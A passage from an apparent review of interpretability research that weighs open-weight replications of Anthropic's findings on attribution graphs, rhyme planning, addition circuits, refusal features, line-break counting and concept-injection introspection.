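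Freezing attention hides another part of the computation. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model will predict "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from earlier in the text, but not that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because it followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question, the graph shows the model copying the letter B, but not how it determined that B was correct. Anthropic has since extended the method to cover attention, but as of August 2025 nobody had reproduced the extension on an open-weight model.

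Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how the model added 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. Lindsey and colleagues compare it to a record of one run of a program. Other researchers have found that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs instead show separate lookup-table features, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues explain that transcoders can "shatter" a shape like the helix because training rewards them for preserving information, not geometry.

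A CLT can also skip steps in the model's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this on a toy model whose true circuit was known. The CLT replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same answers, and the usual sparsity penalties encouraged it to do so. The paper came from a one-week project, and its evidence from real language models is preliminary. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a similar effect in a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, where per-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features that the CLT collapsed into features in the first layer.

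This flaw would hide intermediate steps rather than invent them, so it casts more doubt on a graph that shows the model going straight to an answer than on one that shows an intermediate step.

Interventions can't always resolve these doubts. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that ablating one feature at a time had no effect for most features in the CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma and 255 in Llama had any effect. Researchers can get an effect by changing a whole supernode at once, but that provides little evidence about the individual edges.

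### Tracing circuits without transcoders

Some of these problems come from using a substitute for the MLP, so one alternative is to use the model's own neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, where its final matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons before that step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's importance then closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

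Arora and colleagues, from the research group Transluce and Stanford University, mainly tested whether Llama 3.1 8B chooses a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". When they set all but about 200 neurons to their average values, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb. Neuron circuits need no extra training and have no reconstruction errors. The researchers also used them to recover the intermediate step in the state-capitals question.

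Ameisen and colleagues found neurons much worse than transcoders, but they discarded weakly active neurons first. Arora and colleagues object that this did not test the same tracing method on neurons, but their own benchmark compares neurons only with SAEs, not with transcoders. They also concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* directly compares graphs built from neurons with graphs built from transcoders, with mixed results. The neuron graphs had lower replacement scores than graphs from Gemma Scope's transcoders at practical levels of sparsity, but not lower than those from TopK transcoders. In nearly every transcoder's graphs, at least 40% of the late-layer nodes were features that closely match a single neuron.

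Those neuron-like features also accounted for almost all the similarity between how small input changes affect the transcoder's output and how they affect the MLP's. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the full transcoder scored about 0.3 in one layer of Gemma 3 4B. The neuron-like features alone scored the same, and the rest only about 0.05. Most of the features that reappeared when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start were neuron-like too. So the other features may help reconstruct the output without matching anything the MLP does, although some respond to clear concepts that no single neuron picks out.

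OpenAI's weight-sparse models also don't require transcoders, but *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* says that they are extremely expensive to train and that developers are unlikely to build frontier models this way.

### How independent the checks are

A joint report confirmed, on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, Anthropic's claim that cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) give more complete graphs than per-layer transcoders. The report's authors include members of the original team, two of whom are listed first. Goodfire and EleutherAI wrote their own code, but they count as connected to Anthropic because they worked with it on the report.

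The larger claim that an attribution graph shows how a model produced its output holds only with qualifications. Interventions based on the graphs worked on several open-weight models, and the graphs partly recovered the greater-than circuit. But a high replacement score doesn't guarantee that the model takes the steps shown, and different transcoders can suggest different circuits for the same behaviour. Much of the evidence for these problems comes from Anthropic's own staff and fellows, who had little reason to exaggerate them. Arora and colleagues, who appear to be unconnected to Anthropic, offer the strongest outside evidence that a circuit can be traced without a transcoder.

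## Testing particular circuits: recall, rhyme planning, addition and declining to answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study about ten kinds of behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They got satisfying insight from the graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present these successes as "existence proofs" that a mechanism operates in some contexts. They also call them "undoubtedly a biased sample" shaped by the limits of their tools.

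All the further tests used open-weight models, so the verdicts apply to the broader claim that other language models work the same way.

### Two-step recall

Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The attribution graph showed both a path from Dallas features through Texas features to features for saying "Austin" and a shorter path that skipped the Texas features.

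To check the graph, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed groups of features in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

The best evidence for the middle step is a swap test. The researchers first ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that represent California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and turned on the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain this answer. The natural explanation is that a later step finds the capital of whichever state the model is representing.

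The swap also worked with places that aren't US states, but these needed a stronger intervention. The experiment doesn't show how much of the ordinary answer comes through Texas and how much through the shortcut, because the researchers chose the strength of the state features themselves.

The joint report on Neuronpedia by Lindsey and colleagues describes a similar graph for Gemma 2 2B. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma activated Texas features and then features for saying "Austin". It also had direct paths from Dallas to Austin. Arora and colleagues recovered the middle step in Llama 3.1 8B using neurons instead of transcoders, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one model or one tool.

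However, the claim that the middle step produces the answer is causal, so a graph alone can't confirm it. The verdict on this evidence is "qualified". If replacing Texas with California in the middle step made Gemma answer "Sacramento", that would be enough to confirm the claim. The Gemma work is connected to Anthropic, while Arora and colleagues appear not to be.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

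When asked to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the newline token, before Claude had written any of the second line. This suggests that Claude considered possible rhymes in advance, rather than looking for one only when it reached the last word.

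They suppressed those features and turned on a feature for "green" at each token in turn. The final word changed only when they did this at the newline. In a random sample of 25 poems, turning on a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". Suppressing the "rabbit" features made Claude write a line that led to "habit" instead. However, Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half the poems they examined. Their CLT may have missed some of these features, or Claude may not always plan.

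Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the same carrot prompt to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They counted a feature as planning a later word if it met two conditions:

1. The later word is among the words that the feature's direction most strongly promotes.
2. Suppressing the feature early on changes the next word and at least one of the words in between, and removes the later word from the output.

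Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both conditions at any point in the line. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so Gemma seems to have improvised.

The same model did sometimes plan when writing code. In one task, it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which in Python means writing "x[1]" near the end of the line. A feature promoting "1" was already active several tokens earlier, and when Nainani and colleagues suppressed it, Gemma closed the bracket early and got the task wrong. Of 60 coding tasks that Gemma could solve, the researchers found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. They gave the other 36 neither label, partly because they excluded cases where the later word was already in the prompt or where suppression produced nonsense.

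### Writing towards the rhyme

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, by Hanna and Ameisen, defines forward planning as something inside the model causing a particular word to appear later. In backward planning, the same thing also causes the model to write words that lead up to that word. Hanna and Ameisen call it planning only when both occur, because a model can carry information about a coming word without preparing for it.

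The researchers tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because the next word should be "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the 14B model reliably chose "an" when "an" was correct. Its circuits contained features for "accountant" that promoted "an". Setting such features to zero made the models choose "an" less often, and multiplying them by five corrected many of the mistakes, even in the 4B and 8B models.

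Couplets were harder. Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for the first line's rhyming sound with those for a different sound. The larger models then used the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which is reasonable given that the 14B model rhymed only about 60% of the time without the change.

They tested for backward planning by removing the last word from both the original line and the steered line and having the steered model finish each one. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often for both lines, so the steered line did not lead up to that rhyme any better than the original did. However, they found a few circuits in which a feature for a word such as "night" became active just before the model wrote "in the night".

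In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion from tests of 23 Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model at a single token, using the difference in mean activations between lines with two different rhymes. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, though less reliably in some that already rhymed poorly.

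To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the last word, and asked the model to finish. All the models chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, and did so about as often for steered lines as for ordinary ones. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal.

These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In one of Maar and colleagues' examples, a line steered towards "-ight" ends with "bathed in a golden light". Once the model has written "golden", "light" is easy to predict, so a line can pass their test even if only its last few words lead to the rhyme. That would fit the "in the night" features in Qwen3. Neither study shows that models usually choose the rhyming word before starting the line, which is what Anthropic found in Claude.

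### Is the rhyme stored at the newline?

Steering at the last word of the first line is also a weak test of planning. That word determines the rhyme, so changing its activations is a bit like editing the prompt. The newline has no sound of its own, so if changing its activations changes the rhyme, the model must have moved information about the rhyme there before starting the second line.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested this on 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They used activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another. For example, they ran a prompt whose first line ended in "fear", then copied its activation at the newline into a run where the line ended in "fright". If the model stores the rhyme at the newline, the second line should now rhyme with "fear". The table shows how often the rhyme switched in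 the largest models when Ma and Rui patched every layer at once.

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma 3 27B was the only one of the 14 models to rely on the newline. Probes could detect the coming rhyme there in the largest Qwen and Llama models too, but those models didn't seem to use that information. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, so the 67% is imprecise, but the gap between Gemma 3 27B and the other models is far too large to be noise. They traced most of the effect to five attention heads.

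Maar and colleagues had already found that steering at the newline worked clearly in only two models, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B. Size alone evidently isn't enough, since a Llama model more than twice as large as Gemma 3 27B doesn't use the newline. Even in Gemma 3 27B, the patch carries over a rhyming sound, which doesn't show that the model had already chosen a particular word, as Claude seems to have done with "rabbit".

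*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) is the closest replication of Anthropic's experiment, using public CLTs for four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Jacopin suppressed features for the expected rhyme and turned on a feature for another word, at each token in turn. As in Claude, the intervention worked at only one position, but this was almost always the last token of the prompt, right before the rhyming word, and never the newline. Random features also had their largest effect at that token, though a much smaller one, so the position is weak evidence about planning.

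In those tests the model had only one word left to write, so Jacopin also ended the prompt at the newline and let the model write the whole line. In Gemma 2 2B, steering towards "around" at the newline made "around" the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but it didn't change the rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with the original "about".

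Jacopin found features by the words they promote, while Anthropic found them by tracing back from a finished line, so Jacopin's search could have missed the relevant ones. Patching avoids this problem because it copies all the activations at the newline. Jacopin patched Gemma 2 2B at every layer, and the rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. The experiment was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%. Jacopin treats the result as a limit on where Anthropic's finding applies, not as a refutation.

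The claim that language models choose a rhyme before writing the line is therefore "qualified". The small models tested seem to choose it late, and the two models that clearly use the newline are both Gemmas. Ma, Rui and Jacopin are unconnected to Anthropic. Each of the other three studies has an author who also worked on Anthropic's paper or the joint report.

### Two accounts of 36 + 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel paths in Claude. In the path for approximate size, features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. In the path for last digits, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, these results point to 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

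The last-digit feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and Claude uses it outside arithmetic problems too. It is active, for example, when Claude predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number plus 1959 gives the year, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the feature determines the last digit. (Asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the 1, which is not what the graph shows.)

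A month earlier, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, had given a different account of three open-weight models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the models represent a number a using a straight line and four circles, which together form a kind of helix:

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A fitted matrix turns these nine values into an approximation of the model's activation. T is the period of each circle, meaning how far one has to count to get back to the same point. On the circle with period 10, for example, 6, 16 and 36 all share a point, much as 3 a.m. and 3 p.m. do on a clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add two numbers by adding their angles, which they call the Clock algorithm. This is how it would work for 36 + 59:

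| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum of angles | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | A multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The straight line gives the overall size and rules out 195. The line and the circle with period 100 would be enough if the model could read angles perfectly, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on that circle, so a little noise would turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle with period 10 they are 36° apart, which makes the last digit much easier to read. Under this account, the model combines a rough size with a precise last digit, as Claude does.

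Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching. They ran GPT-J on an addition problem with the wrong first number, then replaced the activation for that number. Replacing it with the real activation for the right number raised the correct answer's score by 8.34 at the best layer. The helix approximation raised it by 7.21, and a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. The helix therefore captures most of what GPT-J uses for addition.

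The two accounts differ on how the model gets from the two numbers to their sum. Adding angles applies one rule to every pair of digits, while a lookup table needs a separate entry for each pair. Neither study settles this. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the models use an identity such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate that step. Claude's lookup features could be pieces of a helix that the transcoder has split up.

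If so, the accounts may describe the same computation at two levels. A feature for "6 plus 9" would be active when the first angle is near 216° and the second is near 324°, and would promote an answer near 180°. A hundred such features would cover every pair of last digits and behave just like a rotation. But a model could store numbers on a helix and still add them from memory. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite Nikankin and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that models do arithmetic with many separate rules of thumb in particular neurons.

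Llama 3.1 8B would be a good model to test, because it has both a fitted helix and public transcoders. If its lookup features are evenly spaced patches of the helix's circles, that would be evidence that the helix and the features describe one computation at two levels. But the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama than in the other two models, so Llama may partly use another method.

The verdict on Claude's addition circuit is "qualified". An independent group found that open-weight models also represent the last digit separately from the overall size, but its results don't specifically support the lookup table.

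### Declining to answer

When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude responds that it can't find a record of anyone by that name, but it answers "Basketball" for Michael Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues traced the difference to a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be on by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for familiar people and known answers switch them off, and Jordan's name activates those features while Batkin's doesn't.

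Their interventions mostly supported this. When they turned on the known-answer features for the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they turned the same features down for the Jordan question, Claude sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

The circuit might also explain some hallucinations. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that Karpathy did not write. Some of the known-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline. Claude had apparently recognised Karpathy's name without knowing the answer.

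Turning on the features for unfamiliar names did not make Claude decline the Jordan question, although the proposed circuit suggests that it might. The interventions also needed strengths well above the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues take this to mean that they have found only part of the mechanism.

In 2024, Ferrando and colleagues used SAEs on Gemma, an open-weight model, to find features for known and unknown entities, and showed that these features affect whether the model judges that it can answer. Lindsey and colleagues, who work for a developer, write that their later results on a closed model corroborate this.

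Anthropic's study added the default "can't answer" signal, so an earlier paper can't count as a test of it. The Gemma work supports the narrower claim that features for familiar names influence whether a model answers, so the verdict on the whole circuit is "qualified". To test the rest, researchers could check whether Gemma's chat version has features for declining that are active on ordinary questions, and whether a famous name turns them off.

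## How models count characters in a line

Emails, court rulings and source code often have lines of a fixed maximum width. A model trained on such text learns to predict where each line breaks, although it receives only tokens and not their lengths in characters. Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, and outsiders have since looked for the same character counting in five families of open-weight models.

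*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text with at most 50 characters per line. The current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. The next word should be "aluminum", but a space and that word would bring the line to 51, so Claude predicts a line break. If the atomic number were 50 instead, the next word would be "tin", which fits. To get both cases right, a model has to count the characters so far, infer the line limit from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of a word it hasn't written yet.

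### The curve in Claude's activations

Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. After layer 1, a linear probe could predict the number of characters since the last line break with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. Despite the probe's accuracy, Claude doesn't store the count along a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150 and calculated the principal components of the 150 averages. Six components accounted for 95% of the variance, and within them the averages formed a twisting curve.

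Ten features from a crosscoder lie along this curve. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths show where the count falls between them. The features are said to "tile" the curve.

A curve also makes it easier to compare the count with the line width. An attention head scores each earlier token by multiplying a vector from the current token with a vector from the earlier one (a dot product). If the count and the width were single numbers, their product would just grow with both and give no sign that the line was nearly full. On a curve, the head can rotate one to line up with the other. In an invented example, a count of i sits on a circle at an angle of 2i degrees, and a width of k at 2k degrees. If the head rotates the counts by 10 degrees, the score is:

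score = cos(2k − 2i − 10°)

This score is highest when k − i = 5, so the head responds most strongly when five characters are left, whatever the line width. On a circle the peak is broad, and the score is still 0.98 with ten characters left. Claude's curve bends through more dimensions than a circle does, and several "boundary heads" respond at different distances from the end of the line. These heads attend to the previous line break, where Claude stores the width of the line that has just ended.

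Besides describing the curve's geometry, Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Claude uses the curve. Ablating the part of activation space that contains it made Claude much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its predictions of other tokens. In the aluminum example, they subtracted the average activation for the real character count and added the average for a different count. This changed whether Claude broke the line, even when they altered only the six dimensions that contain the curve.

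The causal evidence for the attention heads is less direct. Part of the argument comes from the heads' weights, and part from an experiment with the string "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum text drew some of the counting heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect, and strings that drew away more attention tended to disrupt the prediction more.

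### The same task in five model families

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) took 1,000 web documents that had no line breaks and wrapped them at 150 characters. They measured how often a model's top prediction contained a line break where one was due, then trained linear probes at every layer to predict the number of characters since the last break.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe R² | Layer of best probe | Variance in top three components |
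|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 0.791 | 5 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 64–75% | 0.491 | 18 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% | 0.363 | 6 | 78.8% |

(The accuracy ranges for Gemma 3 and GPT-2 cover all the sizes tested. The accuracy test left out Llama.)

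Larger models aren't always better at predicting line breaks. GPT-2 XL predicted 19.7% of them, while Pythia-410m, with about a quarter as many parameters, predicted 63.8%. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the difference comes from the training data. Even a model that counts perfectly can't reach 100%, because it can't predict the next word with certainty. The measure also excludes false alarms, so breaking lines too early doesn't lower a model's score.

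In the open models, the best layer was never one of the first two, and no layer reached the R² of 0.985 that Claude had after layer 1. Anthropic's claim of an accurate count in the first two layers, which it made only about Claude, therefore does not hold for language models in general. However, the layer at which the count becomes accurate is a poor criterion for whether two models share a mechanism.

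Sinii and Balagansky point out that their probes are correlational. This matters because, in the table, Gemma 3 4B predicts line breaks far better than Pythia-160m but has a much lower probe score.

The probes may be detecting a count of tokens rather than characters. Tokens average about 4.5 characters. If their lengths vary independently with a standard deviation of about 2.5, counting tokens since the last line break would predict the number of characters with an R² of roughly 0.94. That is higher than any open model's score but lower than Claude's. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude's first layer starts from something like a token count, then corrects it for long and short tokens.

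A model that only counted tokens would typically be off by about 14 characters, or two to three words, at the end of a 150-character line. That is hard to reconcile with Gemma 2 9B's 78%, so Gemma probably does better than counting tokens, but the probes don't show that it does. They also can't distinguish characters used from characters left, because the two add up to about 150 when every line has the same limit. Anthropic avoided this problem by varying the line width.

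### Features along the path

Sinii and Balagansky also searched public SAEs for features whose average activity changed most along the line. Many were active mainly in one stretch of the line. For example, one Llama feature peaks near character 62 and one Gemma feature near 69. The peaks of the top 20 features covered almost the whole line in Llama, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-2. The automatic labels often didn't describe this role, so a search by label would probably not have found these features.

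They then compared the full path of average activations with its projection onto the space spanned by the selected features' directions. The two paths nearly overlapped in the first five components in Llama and Gemma 2 9B, but the gaps were larger in GPT-2.

This is an easier test than Anthropic's, which rebuilt the curve from the actual activations of ten features. The projection only checks whether the features' directions cover the right space. Most of the path lies in three or four dimensions, so the directions of features chosen because they vary along the line could easily cover it. A comparison with randomly chosen features would have helped.

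Claude's neat tiling may also be unusual. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that SAEs tend to represent curves in a fragmented way. Some features cover a small stretch of the curve, others respond much more broadly, and several may cover the same part. However, Gurnee and colleagues found similar tiling in dictionaries of different sizes, although some features split by line width.

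### Does the curve repeat every 155 characters?

The path in the open models looks like part of a circle in the plane of the first two components. Sinii and Balagansky measured the angle of each point and fitted a steady rotation to find the period, which is the number of characters in a full turn. The period was 154.7 for Llama, 154.2 for Qwen3 8B, 155.1 for Gemma 2 9B and 177.1 for GPT-2. They note that the period in the stronger models matches the length of the wrapped lines.

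Llama's path turns by an average of 1.94 degrees per character, or about 289 degrees over the whole line. It never completes a turn and nothing in the data repeats, so this is not evidence that these models use a code that repeats every 155 characters.

An arc like this is also what principal components tend to produce from any smooth ordered sequence. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, noticed the pattern in votes in the US House of Representatives. They proved that it appears when items have an order and their similarity falls off exponentially with distance. If x runs from 0 at one end of the sequence to 1 at the other, the first two components are approximately:

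first component: sin(3.67(x − ½))

second component: cos(6.39(x − ½))

These make a horseshoe when plotted against each other. If you stretch this horseshoe over a 150-character line and measure its angle as Sinii and Balagansky did, it turns by about 1.6 degrees per character and has a fitted period of about 180. That is longer than the stronger models' period of 155, so the horseshoe doesn't explain their exact figure. But it shows that a period close to the line length can come from a sequence that never repeats. GPT-2, which can hardly do the task, has a period of 177.

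Wrapping the same documents at 75 characters would help settle the question. If the period drops to about 75, it reflects line length. If it stays near 155, the models may really have a code with that period.

The curve could also come from patterns in the training text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found rippled curves for historical years in simple word embeddings, which have no attention heads. They proved that such curves arise when the rate at which two words occur together depends only on the distance between the things they refer to, such as the number of years between two dates. Gurnee and colleagues also expect ripples whenever a model represents many values in a few dimensions while keeping neighbouring values similar.

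The shape of the curve is therefore weak evidence about how a model counts. The experiments that changed Claude's count are much more informative, but no one appears to have repeated them on an open-weight model. The closest evidence concerns other quantities. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B from the average for "Wednesday" towards the average for "Thursday", the model's predictions changed smoothly.

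The verdict on the representation is "qualified". An independent group found a compact, ordered signal for position in the line in most of the open models, but the signal may not be a count of characters, and one would expect its curved shape anyway.

### Brackets, indentation, tables and numbers

In the ICML workshop paper *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar geometry in four other ordered quantities: the depth of nested brackets, the indentation of Python code, the position in a table, and the order of magnitude of a number. They used Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B.

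For bracket depth and table columns, the first component held more than 90% of the variance in all three models, which Bassi and Tomar count as replicating Claude's curve. That judgment is generous, because Claude's curve bends through six dimensions, while a path with 90% of its variance in one component is nearly straight. In Gemma 2 2B, the average activations for bracket depths 2 to 10 are almost identical and only depth 0 is clearly different, so the model may have something closer to a detector for "no open bracket" than a count. Numbers needed four or five components and showed no clear order, although probes could partly recover their size.

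They also measured how much each attention head rearranges the values. For each pair of values, they compared the distance between the average activations before and after the head's query weights transform them. The twist score is 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of distances, so it is zero if the head keeps the relative distances the same. The table gives the highest score of any head.

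| Quantity | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Indentation | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Table row | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Size of number | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.72 |

Qwen's heads twist indentation and numbers much more than Gemma's do, although probes read indentation about equally well in all three models. The Qwen heads that twist indentation most keep the levels in order, as Claude's boundary heads do with character counts, but the heads that twist numbers most scramble their order. Bassi and Tomar suggest that Qwen's rotary position encoding might explain the stronger twisting, but Gemma 2 also uses rotary encoding.

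A final experiment replaced the values along the three main directions for a quantity with those from a token with a different quantity. In Gemma 2 2B, this cut the indentation probe's accuracy from 93% to 43%, while replacing random directions had almost no effect. The abstract on the ICML page describes this kind of result as causal confirmation, but according to the paper itself, the work doesn't test whether the model's output depends on these directions. The probe's accuracy would fall either way, because the replacement removes information from the place where the probe reads it.

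### The untested mechanism

Neither replication tested Anthropic's main claim about the mechanism, that attention heads line up the character count with the line width, so the verdict on that claim is "untested". Sinii and Balagansky didn't examine attention heads. Bassi and Tomar did, but they looked at how a head transforms one quantity, not whether it compares two. Gurnee and colleagues shared attribution graphs of a line-breaking prompt for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, but such graphs hold attention fixed, so they can't show why a head attends to the previous line break.

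Gemma 2 9B would be a good model to try, since it predicts line breaks well and its weights are public. Researchers could look for heads that attend to the previous line break as the line fills up, check whether their weights match each character count with a slightly larger line width, and then ablate those heads. An even easier first test would be to insert "@@" into wrapped text, which requires no access to the model's internals.

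## Whether models notice concepts injected into their activations

A model's account of its own workings can be wrong, as Claude's was when it explained how it added 36 and 59. Researchers usually can't check such accounts because they don't know the right answer. Concept injection avoids this problem because the researchers choose which concept to add to the model's activations. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that some Claude models sometimes notice the added concept, and several groups have since run the experiment on open-weight models.

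### The experiment on Claude

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) made a vector for each of 50 random words by taking a model's activations on a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activations for other words.

In the test itself, Lindsey told Claude that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injection began at the line break before this question and continued while Claude answered. Another Claude model graded the answers, and counted a success only if the answer met four conditions:

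1. It says that Claude notices an injected thought.
2. It identifies the concept correctly.
3. It reports the thought before mentioning the concept.
4. It is coherent.

The third condition is there because steering makes a model talk about the concept, and the model could then work out the answer from its own words.

At the best setting, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. The best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models reported one. Claude usually missed weak injections, while strong ones made its answers incoherent. In one failed trial where the injected concept was "ocean", Claude denied detecting anything and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

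Lindsey also checked some simpler explanations. The same vectors did not make Claude answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so they don't just produce agreement. In another version, Claude could talk about any concept if it detected nothing. It still reported the injected one 18% of the time, so it probably wasn't claiming to detect a thought just to be able to mention the concept. Claude detected random vectors only when they were much stronger, and then in just 9 of 100 trials.

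Whether this counts as introspection depends on the definition. Lindsey sets four criteria, which differ from the grading conditions:

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The model's description of its internal state is correct |
| Grounding | A different state would have led to a different description |
| Internality | The model did not infer the description from its own earlier text |
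| Metacognitive representation | The model represents the fact that it is in this state, and does not merely turn the state into words |

The last criterion is the hardest to test. If an injection gives Claude an impulse to say "love" and someone asks what it is thinking about, Claude might begin "I am thinking about" out of habit and finish with "love", without having recognised anything. A yes-or-no question makes this less likely, because the impulse is to say "love", not "yes". But Lindsey acknowledges that the experiment does not demonstrate this criterion directly.

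In a second experiment, which didn't ask Claude to look for injected thoughts, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Claude's reply. Claude normally said afterwards that the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the "bread" vector into Claude's activations from before that reply, Claude was more likely to say it had meant to write the word. Outsiders have mostly tested the first experiment.

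### Conflicting results on Llama 3.1 405B

Two studies of Llama 3.1 405B, the largest openly available Llama model, seem to disagree about whether it notices injected concepts. A replication that a researcher posted on an online forum in 2026 found no successes in 400 trials. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reported that the same model often detects injections and sometimes names the concept.

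| | Forum replication | Lederman and Mahowald |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 2 | 821 |
| Layers, out of 126 | Mainly 84 | 20 to 90, in steps of 10 |
| Trials with an injection | 400 | 26,272 |
| Scoring | All four of Lindsey's conditions at once | Detection and naming scored separately |
| Incoherent answers | Count as failures | Excluded |
| Precision of the weights | 8 bits (FP8) | Not reported |
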